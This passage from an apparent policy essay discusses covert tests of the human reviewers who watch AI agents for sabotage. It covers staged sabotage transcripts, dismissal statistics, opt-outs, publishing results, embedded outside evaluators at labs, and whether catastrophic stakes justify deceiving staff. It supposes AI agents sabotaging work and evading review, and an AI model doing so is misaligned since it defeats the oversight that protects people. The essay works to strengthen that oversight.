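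An ethics committee does have the job of saying no, which matters because the review of deceptive psychology studies described earlier suggests that people who are free to deceive will often do it unnecessarily. But if the committee takes two months to approve a test, the agents may have changed by the time the test starts. Its members also may not be able to tell whether a transcript is realistic.

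An announced program can continue after reviewers discover a test, because they already know that tests take place. The test in week 30 works much like the test in week two. The program's main weakness, shared by any test that reviewers can suspect, is that it provides little evidence of whether they would hesitate over a real case.

A lab can combine the last two approaches by announcing the program and having outsiders approve it. Reasonable people would still disagree about several rules.

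### Pay and dismissal

Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, while UC San Diego Health promised staff that phishing results would not affect their employment. A serious argument supports consequences. If a lab keeps a reviewer in the job after learning that they miss most sabotage, it spares one employee but puts everyone who relies on the review at risk.

But this test can't identify such a person. Each of the five reviewers sees only 12 staged transcripts in 30 weeks. Suppose the lab dismisses anyone who catches seven or fewer. If all five truly catch 80% of sabotage, there is a 31% chance that at least one will be dismissed. A reviewer who truly catches only 60% has a 44% chance of keeping their job.

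Covert scores should therefore have no effect on pay or dismissal. If the team does poorly on the covert test, the lab can give everyone an open test with enough cases to compare individuals reliably. Managers could then use the open scores to move a reviewer to other work, since the reviewer would have known what was at stake. Testing everyone also means that no manager has to learn who did badly on the covert test.

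### Opting out

University researchers normally let people refuse to take part. In a team of five, refusals can ruin the measurement. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of sabotage and the other two each catch 60%, for an average of 78%. If the weaker two opt out, the lab will report 90%, even though those two will still review two-fifths of the transcripts.

A defender of opting out would say that a lab has no right to a good estimate, and that treating people as more than instruments means accepting a worse one. That argument is persuasive against lying to staff, but less so against showing them staged transcripts in an announced program, which a lab can make a condition of the job.

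Reviewers hired before the program started never accepted that condition, so the lab should offer them an equivalent job elsewhere in the company. It should also let any reviewer ask an outside evaluator for a pause, for instance after a bereavement, without having to explain the request to a manager.

### Staged emergencies

European banks already stage attacks on themselves that their defenders believe, for weeks, are real. Someone could reasonably ask why an AI lab, with more at stake, should do less. How a lab responds to sabotage matters as much as whether it detects it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model, and gives the response to concerning behavior as an example.

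But the banks have detailed guidance and a supervising authority involved throughout, and labs have neither. For now, a lab should still end every staged case at escalation. If a public supervisor ever runs such tests at AI companies, with staff who have agreed to them, going further may be justified.

### Publishing the results

GovAI and Apollo want outsiders to see how well AI labs' review works. Houston's crime laboratory already publishes such results, while banks keep theirs private. AI labs have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because a detailed account of the sabotage that reviewers missed would help anyone planning more. Publishing results also gives a lab a reason to stage easy cases.

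These problems apply mostly to the transcripts, which the lab can withhold. It can still publish how many it staged, how many reviewers caught, how many they suspected were tests, the false-alarm rate, and what reviewers knew about the program. An outside evaluator could read the transcripts and say publicly how difficult they were. The lab should not publish figures for individuals, or any breakdown detailed enough for colleagues to work out who missed what.

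### Who may stop a test

Anyone responsible for people's safety, including the incident lead and the outside approver, should be able to stop a test. In US research that falls under the Common Rule, an IRB can suspend or end a study that breaks the IRB's requirements or unexpectedly causes serious harm. Reviewers can't stop a test they don't know about, but they can report harm to the approver after a debriefing.

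But a manager could also stop a test because of its results. A team that truly catches 80% of sabotage has an 11% chance of catching all of the first ten staged transcripts, and a lab that stopped there could report a perfect score. The lab should still make tests easy to stop, but whoever stops one should record the reason, and the lab should publish the partial result along with the number of cases it had planned.

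### Evaluators inside the labs

The obvious candidates for an independent approver are the outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six-person team equipment and workspace, and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's published conclusions.

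These terms are much better than earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, although the company redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

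OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for three of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The fourth, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Access | What it can publish |
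|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about internal-only models; the full report goes to a board committee |
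| Goodfire | Researchers who analyze the inner workings of OpenAI's models | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these terms covers testing staff. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of monitoring, but it would assess the AI monitors. The closest provision is in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to employees and assess how the company operates. Permission to interview reviewers doesn't extend to deceiving them, so a covert test would need its own agreement.

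Several existing terms would also limit what the evaluators could learn and publish. At two staged transcripts a week, Transluce would get 12 results in its six weeks and Apollo about 34 in its four months. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, so it might be unable to report a reviewer's complaint that a test had been cruel. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which could include many of the agents that reviewers watch.

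An evaluator can at least tell the public about such limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's consent to such disclosure as an essential part of the pilot, and Apollo has already used it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the work, possibly leaving Apollo unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

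### Who could approve a test

Access doesn't make an evaluator independent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on Transluce's requests for further access.

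Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also acknowledged that its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

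The objection that a lab can revoke its evaluator's authority is weaker here than for a decision to halt a new model. A lab may gain billions of dollars by overruling its evaluator on a model, but if it does so on a cover story, it gains only a slightly better estimate and would look bad if the evaluator's refusal became public. An approver therefore needs the right to publish its refusals, and the lab should agree to that before the first test.

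Embedded evaluators have a different conflict that may matter more, because they depend on employees to tell them what is going on. If reviewers learn that METR approved the fake transcripts, they may be more guarded when someone from METR next asks how the safety team is doing. An evaluator that approves covert tests should not also interview staff. It should not run the tests either, since it would then be judging its own plan.

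An outside ethics board could do the job instead. Commercial IRBs already review research for companies, though the companies pay them. Transluce can take disagreements to the safety committee of OpenAI's board. A committee like that could hear appeals, but it is probably too remote to read every plan. The most practical choice is probably a small panel that includes a paid outsider with a fixed term and a former reviewer who knows the work. Each test would need approval from both the panel, which could refuse unnecessary deception, and the head of safety, who could refuse a test that would disrupt real work.

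### Do catastrophic stakes justify any deception?

Some people will find all this fussy. If human review is one of the last barriers against an AI system that could kill enormous numbers of people, then a lie to five well-paid employees matters very little if it makes that barrier stronger. Few philosophers would forbid a lie that prevented a disaster, and this one does hardly any harm by comparison.

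The argument supports testing reviewers, but not necessarily deceiving them. That depends on how much more the lab would learn from deception than from an honest or announced test, and whether it would act on the difference. In the example above, the lab might learn from weeks of lies that reviewers catch 70% of sabotage rather than 80%, but this would be no use if it would add a second reader in either case.

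High stakes also raise the cost of losing reviewers' trust. Let *q* be the chance that catastrophic sabotage reaches a reviewer, and *D* the damage if the reviewer fails to get it stopped. Suppose that what the lab learns only through deception raises the chance of stopping it by *a*, and that the distrust caused by deception lowers that chance by *b*. Leaving aside the smaller harm to the reviewers themselves, the expected benefit of the deception is

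q × D × (a − b)

A larger *D* can't make this positive if *b* is bigger than *a*. If deception adds one percentage point through better procedures and subtracts two through slower or more reluctant reports, higher stakes make it a worse idea. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* at an AI lab, so the size of the catastrophe can't by itself justify the deception.

The stakes can still justify more than usual when *a* is clearly large. If there were good evidence that one reviewer was deliberately dismissing real sabotage, it would be reasonable to check that person's decisions secretly, much as the supermarket's losses helped justify its hidden cameras. But that would be an investigation of one suspect, and it wouldn't justify deceiving the other four reviewers.

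### Will staff stop raising concerns?

The opposite objection is that a lab should never deceive its safety staff, because it depends on them to bring it bad news. A reviewer who has spent an evening on a fake may not mention their next vague worry, and the lab would not notice that a concern had gone unreported.

This objection is strong against long-running secrets and cover stories but weaker against an announced program. The experiments on past deception mostly found small effects on later behavior, and Houston's analysts still speak up when they suspect a test. Refusing to test reviewers carries a similar risk, because reviewers who miss sabotage can't warn the lab about it, however much they trust the lab.

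A lab can't count on detecting the damage and then correcting it. If reviewers raise 20 concerns on their own initiative in the 30 weeks before the program and 12 in the 30 weeks after it starts, the drop could easily be chance. The lab therefore has to protect the flow of warnings in advance. It could set aside one channel for concerns about the company itself, such as pressure to dismiss cases or a manager who ignores reports, and promise never to stage anything there. An outside evaluator should also read that channel, so that reviewers who no longer trust their managers still have someone to tell.
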